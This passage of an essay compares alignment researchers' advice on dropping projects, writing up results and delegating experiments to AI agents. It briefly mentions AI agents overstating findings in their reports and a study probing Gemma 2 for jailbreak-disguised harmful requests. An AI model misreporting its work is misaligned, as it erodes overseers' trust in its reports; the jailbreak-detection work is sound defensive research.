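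Socart also doubts that registration would stop cheating. Most NLP papers use existing datasets, so a researcher can look at the data, find something and then register it as a prediction. Zeny answers that this would encourage people to create new test sets, which the field needs anyway. Researchers may also defend an idea more stubbornly once they have committed to it in public. A private plan would reduce that pressure. The Open Science Framework can keep a plan private for up to four years, and AsPredicted can do so indefinitely.

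The main disagreement is about how much harm a false result does. A false result in a drug trial can harm patients. In NLP, according to Søgaard and colleagues, it mostly wastes computing power and working time, and other researchers soon correct it because experiments are quick to repeat. Stricter checks would also make the field miss more true results. Zeny objects that experiments are getting more expensive and harder to repeat as models grow. The paper proposes mandatory registration only for confirmatory work where mistakes would be dangerous, such as work on systems that support medical or legal decisions, and perhaps for training very large models.

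In alignment, that rule would exempt most of the experiments in the guides. If a finding depends on a few hundred prompts, rerunning the experiment on new ones takes less work than registering a plan and protects better against luck. The case for registration is much stronger when a company will use the result to decide whether a model is safe to release, or when the experiment needs a training run that nobody is likely to repeat. Even a formal plan would take very little time compared with such a run.

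## When should a line of work be dropped?

Most lines of research fail, including many that looked promising. Carlini thought every paper he abandoned was a good idea when he started it. The guides say researchers should expect to give up on ideas often, but differ on whether people usually do it too late or too early.

### Rules for stopping

| Source | Sign | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda, practice projects of one to five days | Nothing learned in two hours | Try another approach; after two or three dead ends, another problem |
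| Nanda, longer projects | Nothing new learned in five hours | Try another approach |
| Nanda, longer projects | Nothing new learned in two days | Seriously consider another project |
| Nanda, longer projects | End of a one- to two-week sprint | Change project unless this one is going very well |
| Perez | Diminishing returns | Switch projects |
| Carlini | The idea fails, the result won't matter much, or a far more important paper comes along | Drop the paper |
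| Schulman | Over several months, much of the time went on half-finished projects | Switch less often |

Nanda's limits apply to time spent without learning anything, so the count starts again after a failed experiment that explains something. The advice to change problem after two or three dead ends makes sense because failures are also evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose half of all problems are easy, and an approach has a 30% chance of working on an easy problem and 5% on a hard one. After three approaches have failed, the problem is probably hard, and a fourth has only a 12% chance of working, compared with 17.5% for the first approach to a new problem.

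Nanda's default is to move on at the end of a sprint, because people otherwise get stuck on projects they are too attached to drop. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar rule that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind uses for exploratory work. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. If the researchers haven't found anything by then that they can confirm with an objective test, they may extend the work only once, for a fixed period. They can also try another approach to the same problem. The post gives a counterexample from Anthropic, where researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding something interesting. Nanda's team thinks the Anthropic group could take this risk because it had early access to new models and very good research taste.

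Perez sets no time limit. He thinks researchers get tunnel vision about their current direction but usually find plenty of other exciting projects once they talk to people.

Carlini drops a paper, even when the research is working, if the results won't matter much, though he might turn a month of such work into a blog post or a workshop paper. He will also leave a good paper for a much better one. When the language model GPT-2 came out, he abandoned his current project to study it, and he no longer remembers what that project was. He thinks switching can be right even when the old paper is 90% finished, if the new one is important enough.

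When to drop a project depends partly on how soon new ideas fail. Suppose a paper takes 100 days and the current one needs ten more. If new papers always succeeded, a new one would have to be worth more than ten times as much as the current one to justify switching. If only one in five succeeds, which is roughly Carlini's own rate, and failures become clear only at the end, it would have to be worth more than 50 times as much. If failures become clear after ten days, the threshold falls to 14 times. These figures assume that equally good new ideas keep arriving. If there is only one, finishing the current paper first delays the new one by only ten days. Carlini also warns that a paper's impact is very hard to judge in advance, and that new ideas always sound more exciting than ones a few months old.

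In Schulman's experience, researchers more often switch projects too much than too little. They leave a difficult project for a promising new idea, which then also gives disappointing first results and needs just as much sustained effort. He would switch immediately only to try something quick with a large potential gain. He also suggests spending one day a week on ideas unrelated to the main project, though he hadn't tried this himself. He thinks researchers looking back over several months should see many small dead ends, but should have spent most of their time on projects that produced something, such as a paper or a blog post.

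Someone who abandons many projects can still pass this test by abandoning them early. Suppose a researcher drops four papers for each one they finish, and the finished one takes 12 weeks. If the dropped papers take two weeks each, 60% of the researcher's time goes into the finished paper. If they take four weeks each, only 43% does.

Nanda's team disagrees with Schulman and thinks many researchers persist too long. Neither side gives data, but both may be right about their own fields. Schulman was writing mainly from experience of reinforcement learning, and he notes that a good idea may show no promise if one detail is wrong. Nanda's team works on interpretability, where many experiments give some result within minutes.

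### What a failed attempt shows

Steinhardt thinks a single failed attempt rules out very little. Someone who says "I tried X and it didn't work" may have tried only one of a thousand possible versions of X.

Suppose an approach has a 30% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each try succeeds 20% of the time, and if it isn't, no try ever succeeds. After n failures, the chance that it is sound is

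0.3 × 0.8^n / (0.3 × 0.8^n + 0.7).

| Failures so far | Chance that the approach is sound | Chance that the next try succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6% |
| 1 | 26% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.9% |

One failure is therefore weak evidence against the approach, though ten are strong evidence. But a researcher can have good reason to drop an approach long before ruling it out, since another may offer a better chance of success per hour. If new approaches with the same initial odds were always available and took no time to set up, the best plan would be to try each one once, because a second try at the old approach has a 5.1% chance of success and a first try at a new one has a 6% chance.

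Setting up a new approach usually takes time, which makes it worth persisting for longer. If each try takes a day, the best number of tries is as follows:

| Days to set up each approach | Failed tries before moving on | Average days until something works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17 |
| 1 | 3 | 26 |
| 4 | 6 | 42 |
| 20 | 10 | 106 |

This helps explain the disagreement between Nanda and Schulman. A researcher who can try another method on a model that is already loaded should move on quickly, while someone who needs weeks to build a new training setup should tolerate many more failures. With four days of setup, the best plan would take 42 days on average, compared with 83 for moving on after one try and 66 for waiting for 20 failures.

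These calculations assume that the tries fail independently, but they may share a flaw, such as a bug in the code that loads the data. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a flaw that makes every try fail, and that without the flaw, each try of a sound approach has a 40% chance of success. The first try has the same 6% chance of success as before, and one failure still lowers the chance that the approach is sound to 26%. But five failures lower it only to 19%, and ten to 18%. It can never fall below 17.6%, because the flaw would explain any number of failures. After ten failures, another try would have only about a 0.04% chance of success, even though there would still be an 18% chance that the approach is sound.

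Steinhardt asks why something failed before trying anything similar. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they were all failing for the same reason, although he had enough data to see this after a couple of weeks. He now tries early on to show that his ideas can't work. He doesn't count losing enthusiasm as ruling an idea out. When he feels pessimistic, he looks for an argument that the approach is doomed, and if he can't find one, he often becomes more optimistic.

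A well-designed test can replace many tries. Suppose a sound approach would pass some test 90% of the time and an unsound one 20%. Failing the test lowers the chance that the approach is sound from 30% to 5%, about as much as nine failed tries would. Other tests can expose a flaw in the setup. For example, a researcher whose fine-tuning runs keep failing can train the model repeatedly on just ten examples. If the setup works, the model should memorise them, so if it can't, the earlier failures are no evidence against the approach.

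### The dispute over velocity

One reader of *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* doubted that researchers can rule out whole ideas in deep learning. This reader thinks researchers should try many distinct approaches, because the aim is to find one deep insight that generalises. The reader cites Michael Bernstein's slides on velocity, which describe a "swamp" where a project needs some technique to work and every attempt to apply it has failed. The way out is to test as many ideas as possible in the time available.

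Perez agrees that velocity helps, but thinks people working on language models should rarely be stuck, because the field moves so fast that it has far more easy gains than most others. Being stuck usually means that a researcher has used up the easy gains on one problem and should look for them elsewhere.

Bernstein's view is closer to Steinhardt's than the reader suggests. In his Stanford University course slides, velocity matters only once the researcher has chosen a question. That choice is the "vectoring" mentioned earlier, which *Vectoring in Research*, a companion set of Stanford slides, describes as identifying the project's biggest risk. If that risk is a flaw shared by every attempt so far, the researcher should look for the flaw before trying another variant.

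The reader's advice works best when the approaches are quick to set up and differ by more than the wording of a prompt, so that a single flaw is unlikely to defeat them all. Perez's advice suits researchers who can choose another problem, but not a team that has to fix a particular fault before releasing a model. Perez accepts that high velocity also helps researchers get through a swamp when a problem has to be solved.

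Looking for a common cause is most useful when several methods that should have worked have all failed. Suppose three methods each work on 60% of similar problems, and there is a 10% chance of a bug that would break all three. If all three fail, the chance of a bug rises to 63%. If each method had only a 6% chance of working, the chance of a bug would rise only to 12%.

### Why Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority

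Nanda's team published its reasons for one such decision in 2025. It had spent much of the previous year on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to a recognisable concept, and that this would make models much easier to understand.

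Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model against which to check an SAE's latents. So Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran the team's tests, looked for something useful that SAEs could do better than simpler methods. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible.

They chose to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, in prompts to a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model. The most important test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets than the 4,046 training examples, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as listing synonyms for key words in the text. The team predicted that a probe using only a few latents would do better on these unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear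 probe on the raw activations, because it would have less opportunity to learn misleading patterns.

The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

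Smith and colleagues checked whether they had used a poor version of the method. Their existing SAEs hadn't been trained on a chat model's replies, so they trained new ones on chat data and fine-tuned others. Both changes helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower for unfamiliar ones, which suggested that the SAEs were losing relevant information.

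They still couldn't tell why the SAEs had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't help. Or the SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. They guessed that several explanations were partly true. By Steinhardt's standard, they had not ruled SAEs out, and they considered their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own".

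Similar results elsewhere persuaded them. Other researchers had found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behaviour. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs even on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how good results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win. An Anthropic study, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse.

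A single badly chosen task couldn't explain all these failures, but they weren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the Google DeepMind tests and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. The team mainly argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods.

The team stopped prioritizing work on improving SAEs but kept using them as a tool. SAEs had helped in this project, where the team learned from one latent that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Correcting such differences probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison may have been slightly unfair to SAEs. The team said it might return to the research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. Meanwhile, it planned to study models that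 reason before answering, models deliberately trained to deceive, and the differences between versions of a model.

In December 2025, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made significant tactical errors. It had judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents, and in the first six months it had learned little about whether they would be useful. A rule to stop after a set time without progress might not have helped, because some of the new designs did improve those scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that such scores can be misleading. In an artificial test with known features, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

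The team now wants researchers to check their ideas against practical tasks much earlier. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises this way of measuring progress, and a commenter on the team's post argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. The team concedes that strict time limits may prevent some breakthroughs, and wants part of the field to continue open-ended research.

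Other researchers have kept working on SAEs. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues that SAEs are especially good at finding concepts nobody was looking for, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Nanda's team had reached much the same view by December 2025, but didn't think finding unknown concepts justified the effort the field was putting into SAEs.

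## When is a result ready to write up?

Nanda thinks researchers can start writing a paper once they have learned something they could explain and defend to someone else. They first have to convince themselves that it is true, then build a case that would convince a sceptical outsider. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* recommends building that case around one to three specific claims, because readers rarely take away more than a few sentences.

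An outsider needs more evidence than the researcher did, partly because they haven't seen the months of small results behind the claim and partly because they start out more doubtful. Suppose an experiment's result is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A researcher who began at even odds should now be 95% confident, but an outsider who gave the claim a 5% chance should only be at 51%. The outsider would need a second, independent experiment of the same strength to reach 95%. Nanda reads papers much this way, assuming a bold claim is probably false and looking for the flaw.

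Nanda suggests judging whether a project has reached this point by listing everything learned so far, showing the list to someone, and asking how comfortable it would be to defend each item. Beginners find this hard, so Nanda advises them to choose projects where the eventual claim is obvious from the start, for example that a new method beats the best existing one on a particular measure.

### From a hunch to a claim

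Nanda gives the example of a hypothesis that a chat model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the activations at that marker, and it identifies the topic of the message 90% of the time. (The experiments and numbers here are invented.) This is only enough for a hunch, because the topic might be just as easy to read at every other token near the end of the message, and the model might not use the information at all.

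Copying activations between conversations tests whether the model uses the topic information at the marker. The researcher takes the activations at the marker in a conversation about soup and puts them into one about a letter to a landlord. If the model then replies about soup, the marker must have carried the topic. The researcher should count only the replies that suit the soup conversation, because damaged activations could also change a reply.

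The baseline is the same transplant at another token, such as the last word of the message. If that works equally well, the effect isn't specific to the marker.

A less obvious rival explanation is that the marker, which comes just before the reply, might hold a plan for the reply rather than a summary of the message. To separate the two, the researcher could write messages that ask for a soup recipe and also mention a dentist's appointment on a certain day. After a fixed reply about soup, the user asks which day the appointment is. The researcher blocks everything after the marker from reading the message directly, so the model can get the day only through the marker. A plan for a soup recipe wouldn't need to include the day, so if the marker holds only a plan, the model should guess correctly about one time in seven. If it does much better, the marker holds more than a plan. A failure would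 be harder to interpret, because a summary might leave out the day too.

The examples also must not be hand-picked. Even if the transplant worked only 5% of the time, 500 pairs of conversations would yield about 25 successes, enough to fill a page with impressive transcripts. Nanda recommends showing randomly selected examples and saying how any others were chosen. The exception is a claim that something can happen at all, for which one trustworthy example is enough.

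Suppose the transplant works on 310 of 500 random pairs, compared with 45 of 500 at the last word. The difference is 53 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But that standard error assumes the 500 pairs are independent. If the researcher made them by recombining 30 messages, the real uncertainty would be much larger. A weaker result would also need a stricter threshold if it was the best of many the researcher had tried.

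Bugs are another risk. Nanda tries to repeat key experiments with freshly written code or a somewhat different method, and would ideally verify every experiment worth mentioning in the paper, or at least 75% of them. If each of six experiments has a 5% chance of a serious bug, there is a 26% chance that at least one has such a bug. If checking catches four bugs out of five, the chance of an uncaught one falls to 6%.

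The last check is to write down the limitations. Here, the researcher may have tested one model on short English messages and used another language model to judge which conversation each reply suited. Nanda thinks more highly of papers that admit such limits, and points out that authors know about problems readers could easily miss. Limitations also determine how strong the claim can be.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
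|---|---|
| A probe reads the topic at the marker | The information is there, though the model may not use it |
| One carefully checked transplant changes the topic of the reply | The marker can influence what the model talks about |
| The transplant works on 310 of 500 random pairs, and on 45 at the last word | In this model, the marker often carries the topic of a short message to the reply |
| The model can also recover the day of the appointment through the marker | The marker holds details that the reply didn't need |
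| The results repeat in several families of model and on longer messages | Chat models generally store a summary there |

A researcher can stop at any row, as long as the paper claims no more than that row allows. Nanda considers one important, well-supported claim enough for a great paper.

Additional experiments help most when their results are hard to predict from earlier ones. If the transplant works on 500 pairs, it will probably work on another 500 about different topics, so the second batch adds little. The appointment test was more informative because it could easily have gone the other way. Nanda also suggests running a more decisive experiment at the end of a project, when the researcher has a much better idea of what would settle the question.

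A paper that proposes a method needs slightly different checks. If the researcher used the marker to build a monitor for harmful requests, the monitor would have to beat a well-tuned alternative, such as asking a language model to classify each request. If the monitor combined three changes to standard practice, the researcher should remove them one at a time to find out which ones matter.

### When to start writing

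Perez starts a document while the experiments are still running, and adds plots and observations as results come in. The document is useful for weekly meetings, and he suggests putting more polish into it only if more people will read it. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* suggests allowing two to four weeks or more to write a paper, with first-time authors at the longer end. Researchers spend much of that time running experiments that they realize are missing as they write.

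Nanda typically recommends starting to write a month before a conference deadline, because drafting can reveal missing experiments. Suppose a first draft takes a week and reveals three missing experiments, which take a week to run and another to work into the text. Someone who started a month ahead has about a week left for comments, while someone who started ten days ahead submits the paper knowing that the experiments are missing. Sometimes a missing experiment shows that the claim was wrong, and then the researcher needs time to go back to exploring.

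Starting a full draft much earlier would waste effort, since most projects don't become papers. Carlini finishes about one in five. If he spent three weeks writing up each of five projects, 12 of the 15 weeks would go on papers that nobody saw. He often writes a best-case conclusion before starting the research, but that takes far less time. He also writes down the paper's central idea well before drafting, so he doesn't lose sight of it while running experiments.

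In the 2026 post on working through AI agents, every experiment ends with a short, self-contained write-up of one main result, for a reader who knows the field but not the experiment. The write-up states the result, explains what the researcher did in enough detail to follow, and then interprets the result. It also covers limitations and how to repeat the work. The aim is for the author to be able to understand each write-up months later and combine several into a paper.

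This is a tidier version of Perez's log. Its main benefit is that nobody has to reconstruct an experiment from memory. Perez notes that one or two missing details can make a result impossible to interpret, and that a collaborator may then wait 12 hours or more for an answer. Results from these write-ups still have to pass the checks above before they go into a paper, because their author checks exploratory results only for major mistakes, and an agent that drafts a report may overstate what it found.

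### Aiming at a conference

Nanda plans the writing around deadlines but warns against aiming at a conference from the start. Researchers who do this may choose questions that look good over ones that matter, and collect the kind of evidence reviewers like. Carlini advises researchers to set out to discover something interesting, important and new, and says the paper will follow. He thinks marginal, boring papers are more likely to be accepted than very interesting ones. Reviewers rejected most of his award-winning papers at least once, and one four times.

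This matters more because reviewers are not reliable judges of good work. Nanda points to a 2021 NeurIPS experiment that gave some papers to two separate sets of reviewers and found disappointingly little agreement between them. Still, rejection can improve a paper. Carlini explains his own record by saying that an unfamiliar idea confuses the first reviewers, so the authors make the argument clearer, and the next reviewers see a stronger paper when the idea seems less strange.

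Nanda accepts that a first or second conference paper can make a real difference to a career. As a compromise, Nanda recommends that mentees do the best science they can for most of the project and think about reviewers only when wrapping it up. The deadline then has little influence on what they study, though it affects when they stop. If they have to make the paper worse to get it accepted, they can undo those changes in the version they post online.

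It can still make them stop too soon. Carlini wants the "maximal" version of a paper, one that leaves no obvious improvement undone. Authors should try a method in another area if it could clearly apply there, and answer any objection that many readers will have. He has spent several hours on an experiment just to change "sometimes" to "usually". But he also warns against running every related experiment, which would take too long and bury the main idea. In the marker example, the paper should include a test on a second family of models, because most readers would ask whether it does the same thing. Someone else can try 20 languages, since few readers would insist on that.

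### Writing for the reader

Carlini says a paper should have exactly one idea. Nanda allows one to three claims but wants them to share a theme, so in practice the two rules are close. Keeping to one theme can be hard. Nanda describes one of his own papers as more like two papers squeezed into one page limit. It explained the algorithm that a tiny network had learned for modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock), and also showed that the algorithm formed gradually, well before the network suddenly started getting unseen sums right.

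Nanda starts a paper with a bullet-point list of its claims and the main evidence for each, then outlines the introduction, outlines the whole paper, and writes a draft. The researcher asks for comments at each step, since a supervisor can correct a wrong emphasis much faster in a list than in eight dense pages.

Carlini usually writes for the person he was six months earlier, before he had the idea. When the readers come from another field, he gives them more help. In a 2020 paper on stealing a neural network's weights, which he submitted to a cryptography conference, he spent three pages persuading cryptographers that they already studied this problem. He thinks those were the most important pages in the paper.

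Carlini and Nanda disagree about some parts of a paper. Carlini wants a conclusion that answers the question "so what?", while Nanda thinks conclusions are often useless and would let authors skip them. Carlini also advises against hedging in the abstract, whereas Nanda wants authors to say there how strong their evidence is. A precise sentence can satisfy both. For example, "In one model, moving the activations at a single token changed the topic of the reply in 62% of 500 random pairs" states the extent of the evidence without hedging.

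Both think good writing greatly affects how much a paper matters. The method in Carlini's membership inference paper no longer really matters, so he believes the paper became a standard reference because it explained the problem clearly. He is guessing about his own success, but time spent on writing is easy to justify. If 300 people read a paper, and an extra day of editing saves each of them two minutes, they save ten hours between them.

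### Should researchers publish negative results?

Steinhardt is much less keen than most people on publishing negative results. He argues that readers learn little from hearing that an idea failed, because a single attempt rules out little. He makes an exception for results that come with insight into why the idea failed, which he says researchers can already publish.

Nanda disagrees and considers several kinds of negative result very valuable, including evidence against a promising hypothesis and careful but unsuccessful attempts to replicate a popular paper. Nanda judges a result by whether it should change a reader's mind about something they care about. In Nanda's experience, many reviewers seem to disagree.

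Part of the conflict comes from treating different kinds of failure alike. Steinhardt is thinking of a broad approach with many possible versions, while a replication tests only the version in the original paper. If a team follows the published procedure exactly and the effect doesn't appear, that is worth reporting even if nobody knows why. The same is true when a hypothesis makes a definite prediction that fails. If the marker transplant never changes the topic of a reply, for example, that is evidence against the summary hypothesis, whatever the reason.

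For broad approaches, Nanda shares some of Steinhardt's doubts. A project can fail because the researchers were incompetent or unlucky, so readers need some evidence of competence. If an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the team would get a sound approach to work only 20% of the time, their failure lowers the chance that it is sound to 44%. If they would succeed 80% of the time, failure lowers it to 17%. A team can show its competence by including a case where the method is known to work, or by reporting serious attempts to fix the problem.

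The size of the test matters too. If a transplant fails on all 20 pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If it fails on all 300 pairs in a larger test, the rate is probably below 1%.

The guides still disagree about whether to write up a well-run experiment that failed for reasons nobody can explain. Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders were partly such a case, because the team couldn't fully explain the poor results. Publishing them was still useful, because together with other groups' results they formed a pattern that was more convincing than any one study. If each group had waited until it understood the cause, nobody would have seen the pattern.

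So Nanda's rule seems better for careful tests of ideas that other people are likely to try, and Steinhardt's for the many quick attempts that fail during exploration. Write-ups can also vary in length. Spending half a day on a blog post is worthwhile if it has a better than one in ten chance of saving another group a week. Spending three weeks on a paper would be much harder to justify. Nanda doesn't think the format matters much as long as the evidence is clear, and suggests putting informal lessons, such as what went wrong and how the authors fixed it, in an appendix or an accompanying post.

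### What a paper costs other people

Each paper also takes up the time of people who check it or decide whether to read it. This is becoming a problem at arXiv, an online archive where volunteer moderators screen papers but don't peer review them. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a limit of two new papers a month per submitter from 1 October. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, which led to almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools and calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

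The limit will hardly affect anyone who follows the guides. At Perez's minimum of two weeks per paper, a researcher could write at most about two a month. The limit also applies only to the person who submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

It would affect a researcher who turned every experiment into a separate paper, which agents now make much easier. arXiv has complained about "salami" papers, which slice one study into several, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The 2026 post describes a workflow in which each experiment also gets its own write-up, but the write-ups go on a website and several of them are combined into a paper.

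Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties how much science enters the record to how much time volunteers have, even though researchers with AI tools can now get from one question to the next in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so two rejections use up a month's allowance. The objection is strongest for someone who has three good papers in a month. But unless moderators and readers also get faster, posting more papers mostly means each one gets less attention.

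The limit doesn't appear to have reduced submissions much in its first month. arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate barely changed.

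## How much of the work can be handed to AI agents?

In January 2025, Hughes and Perez still treated an agent that programs by itself as a promising extra. The Import AI newsletter's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that by May 2026, nearly everyone its author met at leading AI labs was coding entirely through AI systems, and increasingly having AI write the tests and check the code too. Most of the guides assume that the researcher writes the code, so some of their advice needs revising.

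### Handing over one experiment

The 2026 post on working through AI agents divides the work into four steps. The researcher plans one experiment and gives the agent the background it needs. The agent writes the code, runs it on a rented machine and reports back. The researcher reviews the work, then edits the report until it matches what they think. To make the first step easy, the author keeps all rough notes in one chat channel that the agent can read.

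The author thinks a person always looks at the work eventually, and only the amount the agent does first varies. One experiment is a sensible amount to hand over before a person checks the work, because bad decisions accumulate. Suppose an agent makes each judgement call well 95% of the time. If an experiment needs five such calls, the chance that all of them are good is 77%. For a project that needs 40, the chance is 13%.

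The code also has to cope when something breaks and nobody is watching. The author wants it to have five properties:

- Determinism: the same script with the same settings always gives exactly the same output.
- Resumability: a failed run can restart without repeating finished work.
- Visibility: it is easy to see what is running, what has failed and why.
- Persistence: trained models and results are easy to save and reuse.
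- Lineage: it is easy to tell how any saved file came about.

The author built a software tool that enforces all five, so they don't depend on the agent following instructions. Determinism makes mistakes easier to trace, but it doesn't make a result reliable. A script with a fixed random seed will repeat a lucky result every time, so the researcher still has to try other seeds.

AI agents change the case for starting with rough code. If an agent writes careful code unattended, the main drawback compared with rough code is that there is more to read.

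### What agents have done alone

Three studies from 2026 gave agents much more work than a single experiment. Chen and colleagues had them train known faults out of small models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to review the agents' work.

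| Study | Task | Resources | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reduce one known fault in a small model | Five agents for up to 48 hours; about 30 minutes of training per method | Automatic tests, some of them hidden from the agents | Improvement on all ten faults |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | Automatic score, compared with the human method's | 15% of the human method's gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, none for Claude Fable 5 |
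| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question and write a paper | Six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time | Authors of the original papers | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections |

In the first study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to raise a score that combined three to five tests of the same fault. The score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement achieved on each test. A method that achieved 80% on two tests and 1% on a third would score 19%, compared with 54% for an ordinary average, so an agent gained little by improving results on only some of the tests. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general ability.

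Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost about $130 in model use, while each researcher received $150 an hour. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general ability. That fits Perez's warning that the first few ideas may all fail.

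Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could learn from failures. The agents' score is also the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of about 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was. The top method did beat the untrained model on the hidden tests for all ten faults, which is some reassurance.

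*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) explains results like these by distinguishing tasks where success is easy to verify from open-ended ones. But the agents did badly on Epoch's task, which also had a clear score. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, and a fairer comparison at equal training times gave 15%.

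Another difference may be whether known techniques are enough. In the first study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which extends a published approach. Epoch started from a strong baseline and wanted something new. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar pattern in autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which agents repeatedly adjust the code that trains a small model. The agents made real improvements, but through changes such as tuning constants and even picking a different random seed, and Karpathy found them "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

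Two newer models also failed to match the original paper on Epoch's task, even though they had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several negative experiments.

The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists using AI* advises scientists to make a question suitable for agents by breaking it into concrete proposals that a program can check, setting up automatic scoring, and letting the AI iterate. This suits a project to reduce a known fault, but the score has to cover more than one test. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimised for just one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

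### Why the two papers failed

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no serious trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

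The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulties. One agent, working on controlling a model's personality traits by changing its weights, planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other had to design an alarm to signal when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals could offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

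Steinhardt warns people against the same mistake. Suppose one of six approaches is sound, but a quick test on artificial data would detect this only 30% of the time. An agent that tries each approach once will reject all six 70% of the time. Both agents had the resources for better tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also had plenty of criticism to work with. Over about fifteen rounds, an AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats or claiming less, and they gave fatal problems about the same weight as minor ones. This suggests that researchers can use AI reviewers to collect objections but should decide for themselves which ones matter. The reviewer was never tested on a good paper, so we don't know whether it would have accepted one.

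The study's design may have encouraged some of this. The agents had to hand in a paper, whereas a human researcher could have abandoned the project. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same problems, but this agent did spend its whole model budget, in just over two days.

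All three studies used models that companies have since replaced. Hong (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newest, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Yet a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both findings can be true, because an agent can greatly speed up an experienced researcher without being able to run a project alone.

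### Checking what comes back

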